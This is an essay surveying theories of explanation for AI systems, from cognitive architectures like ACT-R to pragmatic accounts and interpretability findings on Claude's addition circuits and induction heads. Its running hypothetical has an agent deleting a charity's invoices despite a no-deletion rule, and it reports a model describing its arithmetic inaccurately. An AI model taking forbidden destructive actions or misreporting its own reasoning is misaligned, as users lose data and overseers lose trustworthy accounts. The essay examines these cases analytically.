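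Bello and Bringsjord's *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* also questions whether the standards of evidence for the claimed convergence are high enough. The shared history of the three architectures gives some ground for this worry, because agreement among related architectures is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. Laird and Rosenbloom developed Soar with Newell, Rosenbloom went on to build Sigma, and ACT-R also models control with if-then rules, the approach Newell recommended in 1973.

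*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) raises a different problem that would remain even if the Common Model were correct. A computer's hardware only weakly determines the software that runs on it, and much of what is interesting about humanlike minds seems to lie in their software. Knowing exactly how a processor works doesn't explain why a spreadsheet shows the wrong total. Likewise, a network might fit the Common Model perfectly while most of its answers depended on what it had learned.

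### Architectures as a link between Marr's levels

Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, give a more modest reason to value architectures. They argue that an account of the problem a mind solves can't explain behaviour alone, since it leaves out how long each step takes and where memory runs short. Brain recordings alone can't explain it either, because one region may serve several functions and one function may involve several regions, so activity in a region doesn't reveal what the person is doing. An architecture divides the mind into components, so researchers can ask Marr's three questions about each one.

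In ACT-R, for example, the top level describes how the current situation changes the odds that a chunk of memory will be needed, much as evidence changes a probability under Bayes' rule. At the bottom level, Anderson's group matched five of ACT-R's modules to brain regions, which led them to change the theory. ACT-R originally had one buffer for both the current goal and the current state of the problem, such as a half-solved equation. Brain imaging suggested that changes in the goal accompanied activity in the anterior cingulate, while changes in the state of the problem accompanied activity in a parietal region, so the architecture now has a separate buffer for each. Cooper and Peebles concede that the mapping is coarse and that some regions have no module.

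They also argue that an explanation of behaviour should abstract from neural hardware altogether, because otherwise nobody could reproduce the same function on different hardware. They think that mental states such as goals and beliefs cause behaviour, and that a theory phrased in these terms can describe what different individuals and species have in common. This is the best support in their paper for extending an architecture to machines, though they accept that the claim about causes may be "more an article of faith than an empirical fact". Even if a function could run on a computer, a given language model may not run it. The link to Marr's top level might carry over to a network that faces the same problem, but researchers would have to build a new link to the hardware from findings about the network, because the existing one consists of findings about the cortex.

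### The objection from flexibility

A framework general enough to model anything may not explain anything, for the same reason that God's will explains nothing in Kitcher's example. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue that psychologists make a mistake when they accept a theory with adjustable parameters because it fits the data closely. A good fit doesn't show how many other results the theory could have fitted, how firmly the data rule out the results it couldn't fit, or how likely those results were in the first place. Readers need all of this to judge how far to believe the theory.

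In a hypothetical case, a modeller applies ACT-R's memory equations to a language model, counting sentences instead of seconds. The language model read one fact 100 sentences ago and another 10 sentences ago. Over many trials, it recalls the earlier fact 12% of the time and the later one 71% of the time. The modeller keeps the decay at 0.5 and the noise at 0.4 but leaves two parameters free, the retrieval threshold and a bonus added to the earlier fact's activation. The modeller adds the bonus on the plausible ground that the opening of a text gets special attention.

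| Recall of earlier and later fact | Bonus that fits | Threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 71% | 0 | −1.50 |
| 71% and 12% | 2.30 | −0.35 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.15 | −1.15 |

With no bonus, the equations fit the actual result perfectly. But they have two adjustable numbers and only two percentages to match, so they can fit any pair of percentages strictly between 0 and 100, including pairs that show the opposite result or no difference. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the network's memory works like ACT-R's.

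Cooper and Peebles describe a 2003 study in which Cooper, Yule and Fox compared three quite different kinds of model with people's behaviour on a diagnosis task. Participants diagnosed imaginary patients, choosing which symptoms to ask about and learning from feedback which symptoms went with which disease. One model updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, one strengthened and weakened associations, and one tested hypotheses. Each needed its own additions. For example, the Bayesian model needed low starting probabilities and a bias towards confirmation, and the hypothesis-tester needed a working memory that decayed. With these additions, all three reproduced the main effects in people's behaviour, so the researchers could no longer use that behaviour to choose between them.

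An architecture gives the modeller even more freedom, because the modeller also writes the rules for the task. If one set of rules doesn't reproduce a language model's mistakes, another may, and the architecture will look successful whichever set worked.

### What defenders of architectures reply

The obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the numbers. In the invented case, the modeller could take the bonus of 0 and the threshold of −1.50 from the first two facts and use them to predict recall of a third fact, which the network read 40 sentences ago. The equations give 30%. Because every number is already fixed, a result of 80% would count against the equations.

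Newell had already praised work of this kind in 1973. Donald Dansereau had built a model of how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. It had half a dozen or more adjustable numbers, including the time it takes to move an item in or out of memory. Dansereau measured these values in separate small experiments instead of choosing them to fit people's multiplication times. An architecture can extend this method from one task to many. ACT-R's users follow it only in part, because the threshold still varies between models, and each number that varies leaves them some of the freedom to fit the data that the architecture was meant to remove.

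Predictions made before the data are collected also answer the objection, because the theory could fail them. ACT-R has made some. For example, it predicted that two well-practised tasks would interfere with each other by no more than 50 milliseconds, and a later study could easily have found more. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, which continues the debate about good fits, discusses six theories that critics had put forward as successes of fitting alone. It treats the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, as good practice because it was clear how each theory limited what people could observe, but it finds flaws in the three from psychology.

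The last defence accepts that no single result can refute an architecture but denies that this is a fault. It draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists judge whole research programmes over time. A programme has a core, which its members agree to protect, and a belt of further assumptions, which they revise when predictions fail. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, illustrate the belt with the theory that coffee makes people alert. If people do worse at a game after coffee, the theory may still be true, because the game may be a poor measure of alertness in people whom coffee makes jittery. In Lakatos's view, a programme progresses if such revisions lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerates if they only explain old failures.

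Newell defended architectures in these terms, but *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programs* (2006) argues that he failed to show that Soar had actually developed this way. Its own case studies find that both Soar and ACT-R are broadly Lakatosian. Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, concludes that an architecture can develop scientifically without being directly falsifiable, and that Lakatos's ideas help to judge what its research programme has contributed. ACT-R's revised decay equation fits this picture fairly well, since it repaired the old error about spacing and then went on to help researchers plan practice schedules. (People may also keep an architecture because it is useful to them, but that is a separate defence.)

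This defence works less well for machines. Someone who applies ACT-R to a language model has to say which parts belong to the core. If the 50-millisecond cycle, the decay equation and the separate buffers all belong to the protective belt, they can be dropped whenever the network turns out not to have them. The remaining theory describes only a system that stores information and selects what to do next, which is also true of a thermostat with a timer. It would then apply to every machine, and an engineer would learn nothing from it about any of them.

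### How a theory could earn generality across people and machines

To claim that ACT-R's theory of memory covers a language model as well as people, researchers would have to define, before testing the language model, what counts as encountering a fact and what replaces seconds as the measure of time. They could then estimate the retrieval threshold from one task, such as recalling names from a long document, and use the same value to predict how the language model answers questions about a recipe or a contract.

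Some of the predictions should contradict those of other theories. The effect of spacing is a better test than a preference for recent facts, which almost any account of memory allows for. If a fact is mentioned twice and the distance to the second mention is fixed, ACT-R's revised equation predicts better recall when the first mention came much earlier, while the original equation predicts worse recall. If the network showed an effect as large as the human settings predict, the theory would have passed a test that it could easily have failed. If the network showed no such effect, the researchers would have found a limit of the theory, provided they didn't then add a bonus to remove that limit.

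Testing the theory on one network would not be enough, because "machines" includes systems with very different designs. Researchers would also want to test it on a system it ought not to fit, such as a database that returns every stored fact with equal ease. If they are free to choose a new retrieval threshold for each system, they can fit ACT-R to the database too, by setting the threshold so low that no fact falls below it.

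## The case that an explanation depends on who asks and why

If ACT-R passed such tests on a language model, its account of the model's memory would be true no matter who asked, but it might still explain nothing to most of the model's users. Defenders of the third, pragmatic answer conclude that a true theory is not necessarily an explanation.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) imagines a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him a recent scientific paper on chromosome 21. On an objective account of explanation, the paper explains the syndrome and the boy just didn't understand it. On a pragmatic account, the researcher gave the boy a correct answer but not a good explanation. Kim thinks the pragmatic account suits AI better, because the demand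 for explainable systems comes largely from users who expect to understand them.

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that explanation is objective. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes a passage in which he compares a philosopher's interest in how scientists communicate to an astronomer's interest in atmospheric distortion, which the astronomer studies only to see the stars more clearly.

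### Three people ask about the same mistake

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question's topic is the fact to be explained. Its contrast class consists of the topic and the alternatives the person asking has in mind. Its relevance relation is the kind of reason the person wants, which may be a cause, a justification, a purpose or a function, as Naik and Turán (2020) note in *Explanation from Specification*. An answer gives a reason of that kind why the topic is true rather than the alternatives. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam ate it and not Eve, or why he ate an apple and not a pear. "It was the only fruit within reach" answers the second question but not the first.

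The same thing can happen with an AI system. In a hypothetical case, the treasurer of a small charity asks a language-model agent to tidy the charity's files. Her first message says that the agent must never delete anything, only move old files to the archive, and that every file name must begin with a date. Three hours later, after she has asked it to free up some disk space, the agent deletes forty old invoices.

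At each step, the agent's program sends the language model a text that serves as the agent's working memory. When this text grows too long, the program replaces the older parts with a summary. This time the summary left out the rule against deleting. The agent also had permission to delete files without anyone's approval.

The treasurer, a developer and an auditor might all ask why the agent deleted the invoices, but they would mean different things.

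| Who asks | Why did this happen... | ...rather than this? | Is "the rule dropped out of working memory" an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer (user) | The agent deleted the invoices | It moved them to the archive | Yes |
| Developer | The summary left out the rule about deleting | It left out the rule about file names | No |
| Auditor | The deletions went through | They waited for a person's approval | No |

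The treasurer gets an answer because the loss of the rule caused the difference between what happened and what she expected. If the rule had stayed in the text, the agent would have moved the invoices. She also learns to repeat the rule partway through next time.

The developer has read the log and knows that the rule dropped out. She wants to know why, so the answer that it dropped out only repeats her question. She needs an explanation such as "the summary keeps the rules that the agent has used recently, and the agent had used the naming rule on every file but hadn't yet needed the rule about deleting."

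The auditor compares deletions that went through with deletions that stopped for approval. The rule is missing in both cases, so its loss can't explain the difference. The auditor's explanation is therefore that the agent had permission to delete files on its own.

"The rule dropped out of working memory" would be false for all three if the rule was still in the text when the agent deleted the invoices. The language model might have received both the rule and the later request and followed the request. The developer can check whether the rule was there by reading the text that the program sent at that step.

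An explanation can also be false even when the fact it cites is true. Suppose the rule did drop out, but the agent would have deleted the invoices anyway because of the request for disk space. Then the missing rule doesn't explain the deletion. The developer can test for this as with the note about Danny's keys, but by putting the rule back rather than taking a note out.

"Working memory" could also mean something inside the network. The claim would then be that the rule was in the text but no longer in whatever the network was keeping active. A researcher would have to test this by finding the relevant activity in the network and changing it, because reading the text can't settle it.

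### Explaining as something people do

Van Fraassen's analysis is about questions and answers, whereas the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in a 1983 theory, started from the act of explaining. Sovrano and Vitali (2021) quote his definition in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*. A speaker explains by saying something with the intention of making a question understandable, by letting the listener know that what was said is a correct answer to it. The definition requires both correctness and an attempt to produce understanding, and Achinstein stressed that a correct answer doesn't necessarily produce understanding. For example, a developer who sends the treasurer the code for the summary has told her nothing false, but she probably won't understand any more than before.

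Achinstein also allowed an explainer to leave out whatever the listener can supply. "The rule dropped out" may be enough for another developer, but the treasurer also needs to hear that the agent works from a text of limited length. Achinstein used the term "instructions" for conditions that the context can impose on an answer. For the auditor, these might include a legal requirement.

It is not obvious how to apply this to software, since an explanation screen presumably has no intentions. Sovrano and Vitali replace the intention with something a program can do, which is to answer questions the user is likely to have but has not asked. They tested this on more than 60 people with two systems, one that approved credit and one that predicted heart disease. They compared three versions of the explanations. The first presented all the information at once, the second let users explore it through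 "how" and "why" questions, and the third covered more kinds of question and let users type their own. Answering more questions made the explanations significantly more effective. But this result doesn't favour Achinstein over Strevens, who could accept that people do better when their questions are answered.

### The objection that anything could explain anything

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that if nothing restricts van Fraassen's relevance relation, any truth can explain anything. In the formal version that Naik and Turán describe, a relevance relation can be any relation between an answer and a topic with its alternatives. If the treasurer asked why the agent deleted the invoices, someone could answer that the moon was full and define a relevance relation that links the full moon to the deletion and to nothing else. If the moon really was full that night, this answer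 would meet the requirement, and van Fraassen's analysis seems to have no way to rule it out.

Van Fraassen did offer criteria for ranking answers, which Harding and colleagues reconstruct. One answer is better than another if it is more probable given what people already know, if it does more to favour the topic over the alternatives, or if it makes the other answer irrelevant. Harding and colleagues object that the last criterion always ranks the latest link in a chain of causes highest. In the treasurer's case, it would rank "the program issued a delete command" above "the rule dropped out", because once we know about the command, learning about the rule adds no information about whether the files are gone. Yet the delete command is a poor explanation for all three people in the table.

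A pragmatic account may also allow convincing falsehoods to count as explanations. The company's support desk might falsely tell the treasurer that the agent deleted the invoices because they were exact duplicates. If she believes this, she may be more satisfied than she would be with the truth. Kim asks why it would be wrong to give oncologists a "hypnotizing" explanation if the aim is just to make more of them trust an AI's diagnoses.

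Research on education suggests that an audience's approval is a poor test of an explanation. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) applied five explanation methods to models of students on online courses. The methods disagreed systematically about the same students and models, so presumably not all of them were right. Expert educators found the explanations useful for deciding what to do, but disagreed about which to trust.

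### Context fixes the question, and the facts fix the answer

A pragmatist can reply that context determines only what someone is asking, not what is true. Harding and colleagues defend a version of this reply using an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, which van Fraassen also discussed. After a death on the road, a physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thought such cases showed that explanations have no common core, but Harding and colleagues think all four people cite parts of the same causal history. Each picks the part their listeners need to make a decision, such as whether to convict the driver or how to build the next carriage. If the physician had seen the crash and had to testify about whether the driver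 was distracted, describing the injuries wouldn't help.

If relevance means causal dependence, neither the full moon nor the imaginary duplicates explain anything. The treasurer, the developer and the auditor still get different answers, because they ask about different parts of the same run.

Naik and Turán suggest a similar division of labour for engineers, in which the user specifies what kind of explanation would help and the engineer builds a method that produces it. For example, a chemist who uses a network to classify molecules may want to know which part of a molecule the classification depends on. One existing method searches for a small part that carries a lot of information about the network's output. The chemist decides that the answer should be a part of the molecule, but the network and the molecule determine which part.

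This reply answers Kitcher and Salmon by giving up much of the freedom in van Fraassen's theory. Someone like Strevens could say that it concedes the main point, since causes now determine what counts as an explanation and the audience only decides which causes to mention. The reply also leaves out why-questions that aren't about causes. An auditor who asks why the agent deleted the invoices may want to know what, if anything, justified the deletion, and a complete causal history might not answer that. Harding and colleagues think their formal method could also handle other kinds of dependence, but they apply it only to causes.

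### Testing what the listener has understood

Kim accepts that explanations are for an audience but wants a test that doesn't depend on whether the audience feels satisfied. The grasp-ability test has three conditions. The audience must be able to answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation must be reasonably accurate, which for an AI system means it matches the system's internal workings. And the audience must not get the answers right by luck, which a tester can check by asking several variants of each question.

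For example, a system might classify a photograph as a cardinal and explain that a scarlet tanager looks similar but would have black wings. Kim would then ask what would happen if this bird had black wings. Someone who has understood the explanation should say that the system would be less likely to call it a cardinal.

The treasurer could face two such questions. What would have happened if she had repeated the rule partway through? And what would have happened if she had paused the agent for two days and changed nothing else? Repeating the rule would probably have made the agent keep the invoices. The pause would have made no difference, because the program drops old text when there is too much of it, however long ago it arrived. A psychological term like "working memory" may give people a familiar way to think about a machine, but it can lead them to answer the second question wrongly,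 because both people and ACT-R forget things over time.

The story about duplicates fails the test because it is false. A harder case is "the agent gets tired after a few hours and needs reminding." This is also false, but it leads the treasurer to repeat the rule, which works. It gives the right answer to the first question but not the second, since a tired agent should benefit from a rest. If the tester asks only the first question, whether this explanation passes depends on what "reasonably accurate" means. Kim doesn't say how accurate an explanation has to be, and allows a picture of humans descending from apes as an explanation of evolution for a kindergartner, although humans and apes descend from a common ancestor. Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field, as scientists agreed on 0.05 as a threshold for statistical significance.

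Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue in *Explanatory pragmatism* that a system is explainable to an audience, for a given purpose, to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. Someone may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. So anyone arguing about whether a system is explainable should first say who the audience is, what it needs to be able to infer and why, what information would allow this, and who will provide it.

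This helps with the tired agent. The treasurer can draw the inference she needs if the purpose is to get through next week's filing, but not if it is to decide whether the agent can safely resume an old task after a weekend's pause, because she'll expect it to come back refreshed. Someone still has to choose the purpose, and Nyrup and Robinson hold that this depends on the conversation in which people discuss whether the system is explainable, not on what the audience happens to want. A company might call its agent explainable to customers when the company's purpose is to reduce complaints. Nyrup and Robinson count it as an advantage that their framework brings disagreements about purpose into the open, though it doesn't settle them.

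They describe misleading explanations as parasitic on honest ones, just as lying works only because people generally expect assertions to be true. This explains why the support desk's story can succeed and why it is still an abuse. It doesn't help the treasurer recognise the abuse, because she would need evidence about the agent to do that. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026), a later paper by Nyrup, Luke Connelly and colleagues, addresses accuracy directly. It treats explaining as an interaction rather than a transfer of information, and argues that the quality of an explanation depends on properties such as faithfulness as well as on how well it fits the participants' goals.

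### Putting a number on a good explanation

Harding and colleagues calculate how good an explanation is for a listener's purpose. In their model, the listener is unsure which of several causal stories is true. When a speaker says "A because B", the listener rules out every story in which B was not an actual cause of A, then chooses the action that looks best. The listener also considers what the speaker left unsaid, because a helpful speaker would have picked the most useful thing to say. The explanation's value is the utility the listener can expect after hearing it, given what is actually true, minus the utility without it.

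Suppose the treasurer thinks it equally likely that her rule dropped out of the agent's working memory or that her request for disk space overrode it. She should repeat the rule during long tasks if it dropped out, and word her requests more carefully if it was overridden. The right remedy is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, so without an explanation she can expect 0.5. In fact, the rule dropped out. If the developer tells her so, she chooses the right remedy, and the explanation scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

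The developer could instead say that the agent deleted the invoices because it didn't need anyone's approval. This is also true, since the treasurer would have refused. But it would be true whichever way the rule failed, so taken literally it doesn't help the treasurer choose a remedy. If she thinks the developer is trying to help and could only have given one of these two explanations, she will conclude that the rule can't have dropped out, because otherwise the developer would have said so. She then blames her own wording and chooses the wrong remedy. The explanation is true but scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. It would be a good explanation for the auditor, who has to decide whether agents should need approval.

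A speaker often doesn't know what the listener has to decide. Harding and colleagues assume that the listener then wants to be able to change the outcome in similar situations. Suppose that the agent deletes old files only if the rule drops out and the agent needs no approval, and that these happen independently in 5% and 90% of long tasks, respectively. Changing whether the rule drops out would change the outcome in 90% of tasks, whereas changing whether the agent needs approval would change it in only 5%. The speaker should therefore mention the lost rule, the less common cause. If either cause were enough by itself, the figures would be 10% and 95%, and the speaker should mention the missing approval. Harding and colleagues report that people in experiments follow this pattern, choosing the less common cause when both are necessary and the more common one when either is enough.

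On this account, a "because" statement is true only if it names an actual cause, whoever is listening, and which true explanation is best depends on the listener's goals. If the treasurer were told that the agent was tired, the explanation would be false even if it led her to choose the right remedy. However, in all their examples Harding and colleagues assume a speaker who knows the whole causal story and wants only to help. They think later work could drop both assumptions. A company explaining why its own product deleted someone's files may not satisfy either.

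### An experiment with adapted explanations

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, trained a program to adapt its explanations to a listener. One network, the speaker, received an image classifier's internal representation of a photograph of a bird and produced six claims about the bird, such as "yellow belly". Another network, the listener, guessed which of 200 species the classifier had chosen, using the claims alone. The listener was right 13% of the time when the training favoured claims only for being true of the photograph, and 53% of the time when it also favoured claims that helped the listener guess correctly.

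The researchers then tested the explanations on 40 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of five species, labelled Bird A to Bird E, and passed a short quiz. Each then identified 20 birds from written claims, without seeing the photographs. The claims came from five sources: a random one, an existing method called V-IP, a literal speaker trained only on truth, a speaker trained to help a listener, and one trained to help a listener who prefers claims about the head, colours and patterns. Overall, the participants did better with the last two, particularly the one adapted to those preferences, but the results varied by species.

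| Species | Literal speaker | Speaker trained to help a listener | Speaker adapted to preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 36% |

Both birds are yellow. For the goldfinch, the literal speaker made true claims but none about yellow, while the adapted speaker mentioned the black wings and forehead that distinguish the goldfinch from the warbler. For the warbler, the adapted speaker did worst, apparently because it left out the bill, which would have helped. The adapted speaker preferred heads, colours and patterns because the researchers guessed that most people recognise these easily, but they did not measure this in the participants. Each percentage is based on only about 32 responses.

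The experiment supports the claim that a true description can be useless to its audience. It is weaker evidence about explaining AI, because Teneggi and colleagues checked the claims against the photographs, not the process inside the classifier. A goldfinch does have a black forehead, but the classifier may have ignored it. If so, "it classified the bird as a goldfinch because of its black forehead" is false by Harding and colleagues' rule, even though it helps a reader guess the answer. The claims do have some connection to the classifier, since the speaker works from the classifier's internal representation and the simulated listener tended to do better on species that the classifier identified more accurately. Teneggi and colleagues suggest that future versions could use only features that matter statistically to the classifier's predictions.

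They also found that helping a listener may conflict with getting the facts right. In a test on chest X-rays, the speaker trained to help a listener raised the simulated listener's accuracy from 85% to 99%, but its claims about the scans were less accurate than the literal speaker's. A developer who measured only how well listeners guessed would have chosen the less accurate explanations.

### One architecture for several audiences

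A cognitive architecture can be objectively true of a system and still provide different explanations for different people. A correct account of the treasurer's agent would describe what its working memory holds, how the program shortens the text, and which actions need approval. The treasurer, the developer and the auditor could all get their answers from the same account. But the architecture doesn't include what each person is trying to decide, so they have to supply that themselves.

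Some questions about an AI system can't be answered by any cognitive architecture. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis whose users didn't want to know what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, call such answers institutional explanations and argue that medical professionals need them to justify relying on these systems. Even an accurate theory of the tool's memory wouldn't include how well the tool did in trials.

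In other cases, the audience wants to know a cause that nobody knows. *Explainable AI in healthcare* points out that many of the people involved, from patients to people who write medical guidelines, want causal explanations that current methods often can't provide. If the treasurer's rule was still in the text and the language model didn't follow it, the account of the agent's program would not explain why, even if it were reworded for the treasurer.

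Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "explanation". Strevens could say that the loss of the rule explained the deletion before anyone asked, while van Fraassen could say that it became an explanation only in answer to the treasurer's question. An engineer could fix the agent without deciding between them. Their disagreement matters more when a theory is false but useful in practice. An ACT-R model in which the rule fades with time might predict fairly well when the treasurer needs to repeat it, because the agent's text usually grows over time. The model would be wrong if the agent sat idle overnight, since the rule would fade in the model but stay in the text. A pragmatist could still accept the model as an explanation for a treasurer whose agent never sits idle, but would then have to say how false an explanation can be.

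## The case that AI systems need explanations of their own kind

According to the fourth answer, an ACT-R model's mistake about the idle agent is typical of what happens when people apply a theory of human minds to a machine.

Cognitive architectures describe minds that work under particular limits. ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle presumably reflects the speed of brains. Its modules for sight and movement are designed for a body with one pair of eyes and one pair of hands. Its memory makes recent facts easier to recall, partly because keeping every fact ready would take too many resources. People also have only one lifetime to learn.

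A language model doesn't have these limits in the same form. In training it processes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. When it answers a question, all the preceding text stays in its input, and attention gives each earlier position a weight and combines the positions' contents in proportion. The sceptic argues that the model's own limits come from what training rewarded and the circuits training built, so an explanation of its behaviour should start there.

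### Explaining a model by its training

The argument from training goes back to *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which begins by comparing two birds. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds and has to find them again months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on hidden seeds. The birds' memories differ because the two species had different problems to solve.

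A language model is shaped by the problem of predicting the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task is decoding a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

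The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. Given the same sentence in both codes, GPT-4 correctly decoded the shift-of-13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but turned the shift-of-12 version into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

An ACT-R modeller could attribute the advantage of 13 to practice, since facts about a familiar code would be more active in memory. The apocalypse output is harder to explain, because a person who decodes one letter at a time makes slips, and may misread an odd word as a more likely one, but seldom ends up with a different, fluent sentence.

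McCoy and colleagues conclude that people should treat language models as "a distinct type of system" instead of evaluating them as if they were human. Their method, however, comes from research on people. John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, had proposed describing the problem a mind solves in terms of its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these become the training task, the training text and the network's design.

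After GPT-4, OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, to reason at length in writing before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy at decoding ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, but used far more hidden reasoning on the second-letter version.

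This fits the argument from training reasonably well, because a second kind of training weakened the effects of the first without removing them. It also makes the argument harder to test, because a model that gets nearly everything right leaves few errors to explain. o1 is now two years old, so the figures of 47% and 92% may not apply to its successors.

Explanations based on a model's training belong to Marr's top level, the computational level. They predict which messages the model will get wrong but don't describe how it decodes any of them. The sceptic needs an account of the model's circuits to explain the decoding.

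### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable imitation of parts of the network from "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and mapped how the features affect one another.

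"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One is approximate, and combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Neither route carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens.

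The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when the researchers traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, which built whatever circuits improved its answers.

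Psychologists have often modelled people's thinking from what they say while solving a problem. Applying this method to the language model's reply would produce an ACT-R model with a rule for carrying and a place to hold the 1. The ACT-R model would get 95 and match everything in the reply, but it would describe how the people who wrote the training text add, rather than how the language model does.

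The features affect the model's answers. In one test, the model had to complete a citation by predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

People's reports of their own thinking can be wrong too, though someone who learned to carry digits at school usually learned to describe the procedure while learning to do it. The steps a model writes out before it answers may be better evidence than a description it gives afterwards, because the model can use those steps to reach the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that the written steps often misrepresent the internal process, so a researcher would have to test them in the same way as the note about Danny's keys.

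The addition finding also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations cover a small fraction of what the network does. The unexplained part could include a step that carries the 1. Part of the circuit also resembles human arithmetic, since many people memorise the sums of single digits.

A bigger problem for the sceptic is that the feature for adding 6 and 9 appeared in many settings, including tables of astronomical measurements. A cognitive architecture is supposed to describe parts that serve many tasks, as this one does. The finding is therefore evidence against borrowing this network's architecture from people, but not against the network having its own.

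### Recalling things in order

The sceptic's case is weaker if particular human mechanisms appear in networks anyway, and researchers have looked hardest for mechanisms of memory. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with a theory of episodic memory, the memory for particular events. The theory explains how people recall a list of words when they can do so in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one.

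The theory is called the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. It holds that people link each word to a mental context that drifts as the list goes on. In a simple version,

new context = ρ × old context + β × latest word

where β sets the speed of the drift and ρ keeps the context the same overall size. If β is 0.7, the context gives a weight of 0.70 to the latest word, 0.50 to the one before it and 0.36 to the one before that. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours, so one of them is likely to come next. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and recall follows the exact order of the list.

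Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR's equations have much the same form as a certain pair of attention heads. The first head finds where the current word appeared before and passes on its position, and the second uses that position to find the word that followed. They also fitted CMR to the attention scores of individual heads in 12 language models. Adjusting four parameters for each head could easily make CMR look better than it is, which is the problem Roberts and Pashler warned about. But a bell curve with the same number of parameters did much worse. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11 with CMR and 1.0 with the bell curve.

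Ji-An and colleagues disabled the 10% of attention heads that CMR, a model of human memory, fitted best. This made most of the language models they tested worse at using earlier text to predict later text than disabling the same number of random heads did. They are cautious about this result because disabling a head removes everything it does, so the damage may have nothing to do with the head's resemblance to human memory.

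In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured the models' predictions instead of their attention. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. Each version received a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle. People in this situation favour the word's neighbours on both sides, and the preference declines gradually with distance. Five of the eight versions instead strongly favoured the word that came immediately after it in the list, with no comparable rise for its other neighbours.

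Induction heads did contribute to this. When the researchers disabled the 100 strongest induction heads in the instruction-trained version of Mistral, the model gave the following word a probability of 1.4%, compared with 6.9% when they disabled 100 other heads.

Both studies could be right. Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to raw attention scores. The network then converts these scores into weights in a way that magnifies differences, so a gradual decline in the scores could become a single peak in the weights. CMR can also produce a single peak when β is 1, but this setting doesn't fit typical human recall. Relying on it to fit the networks would therefore greatly weaken the case that they remember as people do.

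*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gives more support to the view that explanations of human cognition carry over to AI systems. It compares how people and language models judge the order of events in a full-length novel, and concludes that bringing back the context of an event is central to how the models remember order. It also notes that attention has effectively lossless access to earlier text, an important difference from human retrieval.

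### Working memory

Working memory keeps information ready for use while someone thinks. People can hold about four items in it and control which ones stay. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models on memory tasks and found them close to perfect. To imitate human limits, the researchers built an agent that had to answer from a separate, deliberately small store.

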